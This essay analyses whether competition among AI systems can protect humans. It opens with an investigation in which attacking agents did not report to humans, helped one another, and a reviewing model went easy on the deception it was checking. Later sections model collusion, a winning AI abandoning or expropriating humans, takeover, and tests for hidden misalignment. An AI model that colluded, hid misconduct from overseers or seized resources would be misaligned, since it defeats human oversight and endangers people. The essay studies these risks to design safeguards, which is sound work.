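METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting humans. It found between three and six, but none of them alerted a human. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. A few raised their concerns with the other agents instead.

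This silence is hard to explain if each agent decided separately whether to alert humans. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that none would is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. Even with a chance of one in 1,000 each, at least one agent would have alerted humans about 70 per cent of the time. Either the agents were extremely unlikely to report, or their silence had a shared cause. Both are plausible, since about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single unreleased model and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

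The agents also helped each other even when it hurt their own work. Some with little time left agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the group. METR didn't notice any agents benefiting from the others' work without contributing. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, which may partly explain their cooperation.

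The agents came from one developer, had the same goal, and had nothing to gain by exposing each other, so the attack shows what can happen when nobody has designed any checks. It doesn't refute the case for rivalry, but it does count against the hope that, with enough AI systems around, one of them will report the others.

The investigation was an informal test of whether a model can check its own copies. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, Sol described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. A second copy of Sol then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but it couldn't rule this out. Sol's behaviour is consistent with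 Goel and colleagues' finding that models are lenient towards similar models.

### Paying for reports

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) calls reporting on other agents perhaps the hardest kind of AI whistleblowing to argue for, because it isn't clear how much one agent learns about what another is doing. The agents at Hugging Face knew a great deal about what the others were doing. They had read each other's plans and in some cases had called them unethical, but they had no channel for reporting them and no reason to use one.

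*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes ways to give AI agents a reason to report one another. A platform could keep a pool of bounties for agents that report suspicious patterns in one another's behaviour, such as bidders who seem to take turns winning. It could also use "shadow agents", which watch the market without competing in it and earn rewards only for detecting collusion. Even an uncertain report could trigger an audit, and the risk of an audit might discourage collusion.

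Bounties could tempt competitors to frame one another, so researchers testing bounties would have to count false accusations as carefully as true ones. They would also have to check whether the agents had moved their collusion to a channel that the shadow agents couldn't see.

### The missing experiment

In an experiment that met all four requirements, two models from different developers might each manage half of a fund, with whatever is left at the end going to real people. Either model could divert money to buy computing time for its own later tasks, but the other could see enough of the accounts to notice. The researchers would already have confirmed that both models will work to earn computing time.

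The two models work together for many rounds, which gives collusion time to develop. If one model diverts 10 units and the other keeps quiet, they can split the gain, 5 each. Human investigators judge the reports. A correct report earns 8 units in some runs and 3 in others, so reporting sometimes earns more than collusion and sometimes less. In some runs the researchers make honest spending look suspicious so that they can count false accusations.

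The researchers would need four groups:

| Group | Who checks the model that handles the money | Reward for a correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | A model from another developer, which also manages money | Computing time |
| Copies | A copy of the same model, which also manages money | Computing time |
| Bounded monitor | A model from another developer, which can't earn or spend anything | None |
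| No checker | Nobody | None |

Comparing the rivals with the copies would show how much separate development helps, and comparing them with the bounded monitor would show whether ambition adds anything. The second comparison matters most for someone deciding whether to create ambitious systems. The researchers could also run each case with and without signs of monitoring, as Dietrich suggests for systems like TRUST, to find out whether the models behave well only when they think humans are watching.

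These tests would also need many runs. If rivals never colluded in 30 independent runs, the true rate of collusion could still be about 10 per cent. It takes about 300 runs without collusion to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. Törnberg's proposed experiments would extend the comparison from pairs to whole societies.

The results would be good evidence for rivalry if the rivals exposed most thefts even when collusion paid more, rarely accused an honest model, and left more money for the people than the bounded monitor did. They would be evidence against it if the rivals reported thefts only while the reward was higher than their share, because a stronger system could always offer a larger share. Rivalry would also look worse if the bounded monitor protected the money equally well, because the rivals' ambition would then add danger without any benefit. If the rivals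 caught more thefts but also made more false accusations, the result would depend on how well the investigators could tell true accusations from false ones.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that can verify each other's promises, so a success with current models wouldn't answer it. But the researchers could imitate that ability by giving the models a program that automatically divides stolen money and that neither can cancel. If the rivals still reported each other, his prediction would look much weaker. If they reported each other without the program but colluded when they had it, the scheme would probably stop protecting people once AI systems found their own way to make binding promises.

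## What the winning AI system gains by protecting humans

The second main objection to setting AI systems against one another is that the winner would have little reason to protect anyone else. Two systems might report each other faithfully and refuse every deal until one beats the other, but humans would then have to live with the winner.

### Paperclips and staples

Yudkowsky made an early version of this objection in the May 2003 letter to Drexler that also contains the analogy of the merged runners. He imagined two AI systems with very simple goals, one that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staples. If they are about equally strong, both would lose by fighting, so they might agree to divide the solar system between them. But humans are using part of it, and both systems get more if they divide that part too.

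Suppose there are 100 units of resources, of which two AI systems control 45 each and humans control 10. If the systems split the humans' share equally, each would go from 45 units to 50.

Yudkowsky thought people miss this because they expect a peace between the two systems to cover everyone. Humans evolved a sense of fairness among rough equals and now apply it more widely, much as they still crave sugar when food is plentiful, though he noted that some groups waited a long time for the vote. An AI system that only calculates how to get more paperclips has no such sense, so it could agree to an even division with its rival that leaves humans out.

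He concluded that, for humans, this pair of systems is hardly different from a single system that wants both paperclips and staples, which would also take the humans' 10 units. If humans acquired a threat serious enough to make both systems treat them as near-equals, the same threat should work on the single system, so humans gain nothing from having two.

The comparison is right once the two systems have made an agreement, and a lone winner is no better for humans. But it leaves out the period when the systems are still fighting. During that period, humans can threaten to help one system against the other, which they could not do if there were only one. The case for rivalry depends on how effective this threat is and how long humans can keep making it.

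### When protection is worthwhile

A simple model shows what happens when that period ends. Suppose that system A is deciding whether to guard humans against its rival, B, and against other dangers. Three things count in favour of guarding them:

- a is how much A cares about humans for their own sake.
- v is what A gains by trading with them.
- b is what their help against B is worth to A.

Two things count against it. Guarding humans costs c, and r is what A could gain by taking their resources instead, after paying for the seizure. A protects humans if

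a + v + b ≥ c + r.

A rival is contained once it can no longer threaten the system that checked it. When A has contained B, the humans' help against B is worth nothing, so b falls to zero. The table uses invented numbers, with c = 2 and r = 4 throughout.

| Situation | a | v | b | a + v + b | c + r | Does A protect humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is still a threat | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | Yes |
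| A has contained B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | No |
| A has contained B but cares about humans | 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 | 6 | Yes |

A's goals and the value of trading with humans are the same in the first two rows. A stops protecting humans only because it no longer needs them as an ally. Even if A promised during the contest to protect them afterwards, it now gains 5 by breaking the promise. The more effectively A checks B, the sooner A stops protecting humans.

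In the third row, concern for humans replaces their help as A's reason to protect them. With these numbers, a concern of 5 would be just enough, but it is harder to say how much concern a designer needs across many systems.

If A used up 0.5 keeping everyone safe and would gain only 0.1 by taking their resources, trade worth 1 would be enough by itself to make protecting humans worthwhile. This might happen if A controlled so much of the solar system that the humans' share hardly mattered to it. Yudkowsky's two systems would still want that share, because they can always use more metal.

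### The weakest player in a three-way duel

The weakest party in a contest sometimes does surprisingly well. Futility Closet (2010) gives an example from a 1971 book by David Silverman, who wondered whether it held a lesson for international relations. Red, Black and Gray take turns shooting, in that order, until only one is alive. Red hits one time in three, Black hits two times in three, and Gray never misses.

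Red does best by missing on purpose. Black then fires at Gray, who is the greater danger. If Black hits, Red has the first shot in a duel with Black and wins it with probability 3/7. If Black misses, Gray kills Black, and Red gets one shot at Gray. Red's chance of surviving is therefore

(2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63,

or about 40 per cent. Black survives 38 per cent of the time and Gray only 22 per cent. If Red aimed at Gray with the first shot, Red's chance would be about 31 per cent, because a hit would leave Red facing Black with Black to fire next. Aiming at Black would lower it to 26 per cent.

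Red's strategy depends on having a gun that still works when the fight between the other two is over, so it doesn't show that humans would be safe if they stayed out and let the strong systems weaken each other. If Red hit only one time in ten, the same strategy would give a 13 per cent chance of survival. At one time in a hundred, the chance would be about 1.3 per cent. If Red always missed, Red would never survive, because nothing would stop the last opponent from firing until Red was dead. Helping A against B gives humans influence only while B is a threat, so to be safe afterwards they need something that works against A.

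The puzzle differs from a contest between AI systems in other ways. Black and Gray can't make a truce, and neither would gain by shooting Red first, whereas an AI system might seize the humans' power stations to use against its rival. On the other hand, the rules of the duel force the last two players to fight, while a winning AI system could leave humans alone.

### Rivals that are never finally beaten

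One could defend the scheme by arguing that A will always have rivals. B might survive in hidden copies, or another developer might build a third system, C. A would then always have some use for human allies, so b would never reach zero.

However, in the example A stops protecting humans once b falls below 5, while human help is still worth something. That help will probably matter less as the AI systems grow stronger, even if their rivalry is as fierce as ever. If b starts at 6 and halves every year, protection stops after about three months.

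People who can help A can also help A's enemies. If they know how to build C and A fears new rivals, A might feel safer without them. Suppose A counts that danger as a loss of 2. After B's defeat, b is then −2, so the prospect of future rivals has made humans less safe. This reply therefore works only if humans are reliable allies whose help A can't easily replace.

Its defenders add that AI systems need people to maintain the servers, mine raw materials and keep the electricity running. No AI system could quickly build enough robots to do all this, so A has a good reason to wait, but only until the robots exist. An AI system that can copy itself and run many machines at once might then escape the dependence on others that limits human rulers.

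They also argue that AI systems that joined together to kill humans would then have to live with one another. Each would know that the others had been willing to kill a weaker party, and might expect to be next.

### Shelter under the AI systems' own law

The economist Robin Hanson based a case for human safety on a similar fear. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and doesn't need to share the locals' values, but does need them to respect property. If the robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves, humans could live comfortably on what they own, because the world would be so rich that even a modest share would buy a good deal.

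*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias, explains why the robots would keep to that law. Short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight. They don't, partly because blond people might be the victims next week, and nobody knows where it would end. The first attack also makes later ones easier to organise, so those who join it put themselves at risk. If the intended victims are well integrated into society, they will hear of the plan early and can retaliate or suggest another victim.

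Suppose there are 20 AI systems with 50 units of resources each, and humans have 40 units in all. If the systems seize the humans' property and divide it equally, each gains 2 units. But suppose the seizure also creates a 5 per cent chance that any given system will later become a victim and lose its 50 units. Its expected loss is then 2.5 units, so joining in is a mistake. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.5 units and joining in is worthwhile.

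The argument therefore depends on whether an attack on humans would make AI systems fear for themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay that partly agrees with Hanson, explains why it might not. The line between humans and AI systems is one of the most obvious there is, so AI systems could treat an attack on humans as a special case that nobody will repeat. The line would also make the attack easier to organise, since each attacker could guess which side the others would take.

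The essay suggests blurring the line between humans and machines by having many kinds of robots, mixtures of human and machine, and a great deal of trade and friendship between the two groups. It warns strongly against giving them separate laws. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, similarly recommends that humans and robots live among each other and share the institutions that keep the peace.

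Hanson saw no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate retirees. But retirees have children and friends who care about them, so their safety doesn't show how well the law protects people who get no sympathy. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests looking instead at people whom few others would feel bad about robbing, such as criminals or hated minorities. According to the paper, they seem to fare badly but usually better than they would without law, though this impression isn't based on in-depth study.

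One critic draws a harder test from colonial history, imagining a prophet in a Native American tribe who reasons as Hanson does. The prophet argues that since laws and treaties keep some peace among the Europeans, the tribe should register as a nation, sign its own treaties and rely on the balance of power. The prophet would have been disastrously wrong, because European states fought one another constantly and still divided much of the world between them more or less peacefully.

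Hanson could answer that Europeans and the peoples they colonised mostly lived apart, and he did say that violence is more common between separated groups. His argument then holds despite this example, but only if humans and AI systems don't become separate groups, which is a very demanding condition. They already work together every day, which helps. But if most business later takes place between AI systems, at speeds no person can follow, humans could become a separate group without anyone planning it.

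AI systems may also have less use for general laws than people do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture announcement, says that rules help people because people can retain and process only so much information, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. They might settle each dispute with a separate bargain that covers only the parties to it, and humans would then have no general laws to protect them.

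Hanson's argument applies to a society with many powerful members. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that an agent stronger than all the others combined needn't worry about the law, and that three agents holding half of all power can organise a takeover more easily than millions can. A scheme with two or three large rivals is already close to that danger, and if one of them wins outright, it will have no rival to fear. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly argued that such laws must include effective ways of preventing centralised power.

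### Rights and contracts

Another approach is to make humans more valuable as trading partners, which would raise v. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, as companies can. (Goldstein also helped to build the lag-attack-defence model.)

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that finds its system misaligned will want to switch it off or retrain it, so the system has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein describe this situation with four payoffs. If humans and the AI system leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

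A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave nobody to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI system supplies a vaccine formula in return for computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side would have earned 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking.

The calculation assumes that a gain in the distant future counts as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that if it counted for less, the two sides would generally just need more exchanges. This is true only if the difference is tiny. If there is a one in 1,000 chance after each exchange that trade ends for good, each side expects 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 in total, and attacking is better. Trade is better only if that chance is below 0.06 per cent. The model also fixes the attacker's total at 5,000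 however much it has already earned. A real attacker would keep its past profits and compare the attack with future trade alone, so trade stays better only if at least 1,667 exchanges always lie ahead.

Even with these payoffs, peace isn't guaranteed. Each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, and to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous, a sacrifice meant to show that humans intend to trade.

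Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised experiment, researchers let some Israelis trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those Israelis became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two groups were human, and neither could copy itself to replace the other's workers.

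War is also wasteful, which gives both sides a reason to bargain. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both gain from any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

This reason weakens as one side gets stronger. If an AI system has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys 1 per cent of resources, it expects about 94 per cent from fighting and won't accept less in a bargain. Humans could then keep at most about 6 per cent. If its victory is certain and destroys nothing, they have nothing to bargain with. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not help against an AI system this strong, but they think it would have to be extremely powerful. A system that has just beaten its strongest rival, and perhaps taken over that rival's computers, is more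 likely than most to be that powerful.

The rights could help a system become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AI systems a right to reproduce and any comprehensive right to privacy. These limits conflict with the rewards in Brin's scheme, so a designer who combined the two plans would have to reward the rival systems with something else.

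### How long human labour keeps its value

Trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Humans could sell land and raw materials, but that trade ends once the AI system owns these. Salib and Goldstein recognise that human labour must stay valuable to AI systems for the protection to last.

Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AI systems at some tasks for a while, perhaps including delicate work with the hands, and later to be worse at everything. Like the Foresight Institute, they think comparative advantage could lead an AI system to hire people even then. They imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could repair its own servers, but it might pay people to do this instead and spend all its computing power on primes.

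Whether the winning AI system gains by protecting humans depends on which resource is scarce. Suppose a repair takes a robot one hour of computing and two units of energy. A person needs no computing power for the same job but uses ten units of energy, counting food and heating. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, the AI system should hire the person. If energy is scarce, the ten units used for one human repair could power five robot repairs. Salib and Goldstein accept that in that case the system would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

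They think a more capable AI system would be less likely to run short of energy, since it might, for example, develop fusion power. But it could also build more chip factories, and every new chip would need electricity, so its greater capability might replace a shortage of chips with a shortage of energy. The robot might also run on simple chips that are no use for finding primes, in which case a shortage of advanced chips wouldn't create any work for people.

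Salib and Goldstein add that work done by people could become a larger part of the economy as machines make everything else cheaper. Farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy in the twentieth century because they became more productive. Growth in the share of human work would be good for wages, but it wouldn't necessarily make AI systems want to keep humans alive. If people spent most of their money on one another's teaching and nursing, human work could be a large share of the economy while v was close to zero.

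A positive v might not give the winning AI system a reason to protect everyone, either. A system that needed ten million technicians would have a reason to keep them alive. They could insist that it also protect their families, but the fewer workers it needed, the fewer other people their wages could support.

Doing a favour in the hope of another is worthwhile only if the second is valuable enough. This condition also applies to AI systems, which many people hope would return favours as humans do. If A loses 2 by helping B and would gain 5 from a favour in return, A gains on average when the chance of B returning the favour is above 40 per cent. If the favour in return is worth only 1, A loses even when B is certain to return it. People cooperate with one another a great deal but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer them.

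A might still treat humans well to earn a good reputation among other AI systems. But people happily do business with partners who eat beef, because they care mainly about how a partner treats other people. AI systems could likewise return favours and keep promises among themselves while ignoring how any of them treated humans.

### What could still work against a winner

If neither trade nor the AI systems' own law is enough, humans need the equivalent of Red's gun. Salib and Goldstein suggest arrangements for shutting down every copy of a dangerous AI system, and an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI system took over. They point out that people could live without such chips more easily than an AI system could.

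These devices can deter A even if they are unreliable. In the example, A gains 5 by abandoning humans after B's defeat. If A has 100 units to lose and a shutdown would succeed one time in ten, abandoning humans would lose it 10 on average, so it does better to keep protecting them. Even a 6 per cent chance would be enough. But the chance has to stay that high after A has beaten B and has had plenty of time to look for the switch. Destroying chip factories would also do little harm to a system that had stockpiled chips or built hidden factories of its own.

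A device that punishes only attacks might produce a winner that ignores humans instead of guarding them. Suppose it penalizes seizing their resources so heavily that r falls to zero. If a and b are also zero, A would still lose 2 by guarding humans and gain only 1 from trading with them, so it would leave them to face other dangers alone.

The device would give A a reason to guard humans only if it went off whenever they lost control, whoever was responsible. A would then have to protect people from B's hidden copies and from any new rival. But A would also be vulnerable to anyone who could set the device off, including B, and would have good reason to dismantle it while humans still saw A as an ally.

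## Deciding how much alignment each rival needs

Humans need a threat against the winning AI system only if that system doesn't care enough about them to protect them anyway. Rivalry would be most valuable if it kept people safe even when none of the systems cared about them. A more modest claim is that several partly aligned systems, set against one another, protect people better than any one of them would alone.

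### A coalition around humans

The modest claim gets some support from the commenter on Ruthenis's essay who predicted two opposing coalitions, one with some concern for humans. Misaligned systems have unrelated long-term goals and each seeks power for itself, so they have nothing in common. Partly aligned systems also differ from one another, but they all give some weight to human welfare, so it is an obvious goal for them to agree on and they would form a coalition around it.

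Suppose system A wants people to live without ever feeling pleasure, and system B wants them to live in constant pleasure. Each dislikes the other's plan, but both would rather leave people as they are than let system C kill them, so they can compromise on leaving people alone. The compromise keeps only what their goals have in common, so if both also wanted to lock people up for their own safety, it would include that too.

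The commenter compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, arguing that the Allies had democracy in common, whereas Germany and Japan joined forces out of necessity and would have fought each other if they had won. But the Soviet Union was one of the Allies and not a democracy, and it came into conflict with the others as soon as the war ended. A common enemy was enough to hold that alliance together, and misaligned AI systems can have a common enemy too.

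Ruthenis conceded that the essay hadn't answered the strongest version of the argument, but thought plenty of people held the weaker version it did answer. The discussion then returned to colonial history, without settling whether the partly aligned coalition would win.

### Whether the misaligned systems can unite

Systems with unrelated goals can still gain from a deal, so the partly aligned systems can't count on their enemies staying divided. But they may be able to offer a better deal than their enemies can. Suppose humans own ten units of resources and ten AI systems own nine units each. Three of the systems are partly aligned. In a war, the side with more resources wins and takes everything the losers have.

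If the seven misaligned systems unite, they take 27 units from the three partly aligned systems and ten from the humans, and each gains about 5.3. The partly aligned systems can offer more. If they recruit three of the seven, they outweigh the remaining four and can give the recruits all 36 units that those four own, or 12 each. They can give up their own share because they want humans to be safe more than they want the resources. To win the recruits back, the remaining four would have to promise them more than 36 of the 37 units that the seven could seize together.

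After the war, though, the three allies would own 63 units, and the partly aligned systems and the humans would own the other 37. The allies could then start and win a second war. To be safe without buying help, humans in this example need five partly aligned systems, because the five and the humans would together own 55 of the 100 units. If defenders can hold off an attacker with twice their resources, three partly aligned systems are enough.

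In one variant of the argument, the AI systems don't need to care about humanity as a whole. If Alice's AI system is more loyal to Alice than to Bob's system, and Bob's is more loyal to Bob than to Alice's system, then Alice and her system would naturally side against Bob and his, instead of the two systems siding against the two people. Fairly weak loyalty would be enough. But developers must still produce it, and methods that work on today's assistants may not work on systems that make long plans of their own.

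Even so, humans might not stay in charge. A coalition with some concern for people might keep them alive but make all the important decisions itself.

### Ten systems when three are enough

Suppose that three aligned systems out of ten are enough to protect humans, and that each is aligned with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that humans are safe is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸.

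The subtracted terms are the chances that exactly zero, one or two systems are aligned. The table compares needing at least three aligned systems out of ten with relying on one system, and with a harder case in which humans need six of the ten.

| Chance that each system is aligned | One system | At least three of ten | At least six of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7% | almost 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 62% | 5% |
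| 50% | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| 70% | 70% | almost 100% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If three aligned systems are enough to keep humans safe, ten systems are safer than one when each has more than about a 13 per cent chance of being aligned. If six are needed, that chance must be more than about 58 per cent. Rivalry is therefore no substitute for alignment, because it makes a fairly good method of aligning AI systems very reliable but makes a bad method worse.

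The contrast is sharper with more systems. If humans need 30 aligned systems out of 100, they are almost certainly safe when each system is 50 per cent likely to be aligned, and almost certainly unsafe when each is 10 per cent likely to be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relied on the law of large numbers in their ten-per-cent thought experiment, but it helps only if a tenth of the systems is enough to keep humans safe.

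Ten systems that share every flaw are no better than one, and a designer can overlook a shared flaw by treating each system's 50 per cent chance of being aligned as independent of the others. Suppose the designer has one training method and thinks it equally likely to work or fail. If it works, each system has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and if it fails, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each system is then 50 per cent likely to be aligned, but the chance that at least three of the ten are aligned is only about 54 per cent, far below the 95 per cent in the table.

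*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that using several safety techniques as backups for one another gives no extra protection if they all fail in the same circumstances. The paper compares seven techniques across seven failure modes to see how much their failures overlap. Ten developers who relied on techniques with the same weakness could produce ten misaligned systems, even if they shared no code or data.

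The threshold rises if alignment makes a system weaker, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest it might. Suppose that protecting humans takes 30 units of strength, and that a misaligned system has 10 units but an aligned one has only 7.5 because its developer spent time and money on safety. Humans then need four aligned systems instead of three. If each system has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, humans' chance of being protected falls from 95 to 83 per cent. Alignment can also be an advantage. People find a chat assistant easier to use than the raw model underneath it, largely because the assistant tries to do what they ask. But customers may not pay for the kind of alignment that matters only in a struggle for control.

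The odds can also get worse over time. *Redundant AI alignment* uses a mathematical model to examine whether it would help to distribute many copies of an at least partly aligned AI system and have them keep each other in check. It concludes that this would probably help at first and then become less effective, and that under some assumptions it could do harm. One reader suggested that more capable systems might be less safe because they consider more possible actions, and so are more likely to find one that looks good to them and works by manipulating their human supervisors. If this lowered each system's chance of being aligned from 50 to 10 per cent, a scheme that began well above the threshold would fall below it, even with the same ten systems and rules.

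### Averaging out the errors

A more hopeful argument for using many AI systems depends on starting with better ones. The critic who gave Drexler's measures a 50 per cent chance of gaining enough time also imagined many AI systems that all have roughly the goals humans want, each with its own random mistakes. One might care slightly too much about safety and another slightly too much about freedom. If the mistakes are unrelated and the systems have equal bargaining power, a compromise among them should be very close to what humans want.

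The coalition argument requires only a minority of the systems to be partly aligned, and the rest can be hostile. The averaging argument requires nearly all of them to be close to human values, with errors that fall evenly on either side. If every system leaves out something humans value, such as privacy, the compromise leaves it out too.

The critic called it wildly optimistic to expect mostly unrelated mistakes, and somewhat optimistic to expect equal power. A simple calculation supports both doubts. Averaging 100 equally powerful systems with independent mistakes cuts the typical error to a tenth of one system's. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.25, about half the error remains, however many systems are added. About half also remains if the mistakes are independent but one system has half of all the bargaining power. Models from different companies already make many of the same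 mistakes on factual questions, so it would be surprising if their mistakes about human values were entirely unrelated.

### Concern, honesty and respect for rules

*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* treats alignment as a matter of degree and gives degrees of honesty as an example, whereas counting aligned systems means classing each one as either aligned or not. A system may also have one kind of partial alignment without the others.

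A system with weak concern for human welfare prefers people to do well but would sacrifice them for a large enough gain. An honest system without concern tells people the truth and doesn't mind what happens to them afterwards. One that respects rules stays within its authority even when it would gain by exceeding it. A checking AI needs different qualities for different tasks:

| Task | What the checking AI needs | What it can do without |
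|---|---|---|
| Find faults in a plan | Honesty, including a readiness to volunteer bad news | Concern for humans |
| Watch a rival's servers and cut them off in an emergency | Honesty and respect for rules | Concern for humans |
| Guard humans after beating its rival | Concern that outweighs what it would gain by abandoning them | Complete honesty |

Willingness to volunteer bad news matters because a system can mislead people without lying. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* warns that an auditing system with its own aims might best serve those aims by not reporting the most important problems it finds. An auditor that only answers questions, however truthfully, will not mention hidden copies unless someone asks about them.

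A system that can act on what it finds needs more than honesty. An honest monitor might disconnect a hospital's computers to stop a minor offence and then accurately report what it had done. Respect for rules would prevent this if the rules covered the case. But it protects poorly against a coup, because a system that obeys whoever has legal authority may keep obeying after the wrong people acquire that authority.

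Neither quality gives a system a reason to protect people who have lost their power. A winner that follows rules might leave their property alone but still let B's surviving copies destroy it. Only concern for humans would give it a reason to step in, and weak concern may not be enough.

The same ten systems can therefore be good enough for one task and not for another. Suppose that each system, independently of the others, has a 50 per cent chance of being honest and a 20 per cent chance of caring enough about humans to guard them. If humans need one honest report, the chance that at least one system is honest is 99.9 per cent, though the report is useful only if people can distinguish it from the false ones. If humans need three systems to guard them, the chance that at least three care enough is only 32 per cent. A designer can require less alignment from each system while humans are still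 able to act on reports, but must require much more if humans may lose that ability.

### Telling whether enough of them are aligned

These calculations require a probability that nobody knows how to measure. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses two comparisons to explain why a system's good behaviour in tests may be misleading. The cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use. King Lear had to decide how much power to give each daughter before he gave up the throne, having seen only how they behaved while he ruled.

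Concern for people is harder to test than honesty. People can test a critic's honesty by planting a fault in a plan and seeing whether the critic reports it, but they can't reliably test how a system would treat them if it no longer needed them.

A good test would still help more than extra systems. Suppose that one system in ten is aligned, that aligned systems always pass the test and that half of the misaligned ones pass too. About 18 per cent of the systems that pass are then aligned, and a group of ten that passed has a 27 per cent chance of including at least three aligned ones. If only a tenth of the misaligned systems pass, that chance rises to 96 per cent, though the developer would have to build more than 50 systems, on average, to find ten that passed. This works only if the misaligned systems don't all fool the test in the same way and the developer discards the failures, since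 retraining them until they passed could simply teach them to hide their goals.

Examining a model's internal workings might reveal more than watching its behaviour. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* gives roughly even odds that researchers will learn to detect things like deception this way if they have less than a decade before AI transforms the world. But if developers discarded or retrained every system that looked deceptive inside, they might end up with systems that only look honest inside. According to the essay, faking honesty in its internal workings would probably be considerably harder for an AI system than ordinary deception.

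If the systems become too capable for people to test, the obvious judges are the other systems, which makes the argument circular. If three systems are aligned and seven are misaligned, the seven could outvote the three and declare themselves safe. A majority vote is reliable only if at least six of the ten are honest, which is more than humans needed for protection. People would hear the same reassuring verdict whether the systems were aligned or had agreed to vouch for one another.

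One option is to ask the systems for evidence that people can check themselves. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. If the candidates criticise each other, the child may only need to verify some basic facts to find the best one. But the child may still be unable to tell which of two candidates is lying if both make long, clever arguments about it.

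Developers can also choose judges whose reliability depends less on good values. A system trained only to find and repair security flaws gets more reward for revealing a flaw than for saving it for later. If several such systems compete to find flaws that the others missed, a system that hides a flaw risks having another report it. Developers can test the systems by planting flaws and counting how many they report. A high count is good evidence that the systems can do this job, but it doesn't show that any of them would protect humans after defeating a rival.

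## Who enforces the rules among the rivals

Rival AI systems achieve little by exposing each other's misconduct unless somebody is strong enough to act on their reports. Brin accepts that competitive games need rules and referees, but he expects some AI system to cheat in a way nobody foresaw. As a last resort, he hopes that later, wiser systems will see the value of fair competition and find better ways to preserve it, much as parents must eventually trust their children.

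### What courts and markets get from outside

Brin's examples of successful rivalry are courts, markets, science, democracy and sport. Suppose that a builder sues a supplier for selling weak cement. Their lawyers compete hard, but the contest depends on a stronger power at every stage:

1. The court orders the supplier to answer the claim. If it ignores the order, it loses the case.
2. The builder's lawyer suspects that the supplier's own tests showed the cement was weak. The supplier would never hand these over voluntarily, but a judge can order it to and punish it for refusing.
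3. The supplier's engineer gives evidence under oath and risks prison for lying.
4. The court awards the builder £1 million. If the supplier doesn't pay, officials can take the money from its bank account.

The lawyers know what to look for and what to argue, but neither can force the other side to do anything.

Short-sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, are the closest thing in financial markets to Brin's whistle-blowing AI systems. Suppose one suspects that a company has invented half its sales. She can count the lorries leaving its warehouse and publish the number, but she needs a regulator to obtain its bank records. Prosecutors can charge the directors if she is right, or her if she made the story up. She can rely on getting her profit because a court would make her broker pay. Without a state to enforce the rules, the company might find it easier to threaten her than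 to keep honest accounts.

Elections and sport also depend on enforcement. A defeated president leaves office partly because soldiers and officials will obey the winner, and a league can expel a team that ignores the referee. Science needs the least force because a chemist can refute a rival by repeating an experiment, and the rival can't do much harm in return. Rivalry can therefore work with little coercion when evidence is easy to check and the losers are harmless. Those conditions may hold for AI critics looking for faults in a document, but not for AI systems competing for servers.

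### When nobody is stronger than the contestants

Two lawyers can safely oppose each other in court because neither can overthrow it. Without a court, the supplier would keep the money unless the builder could take it by force.

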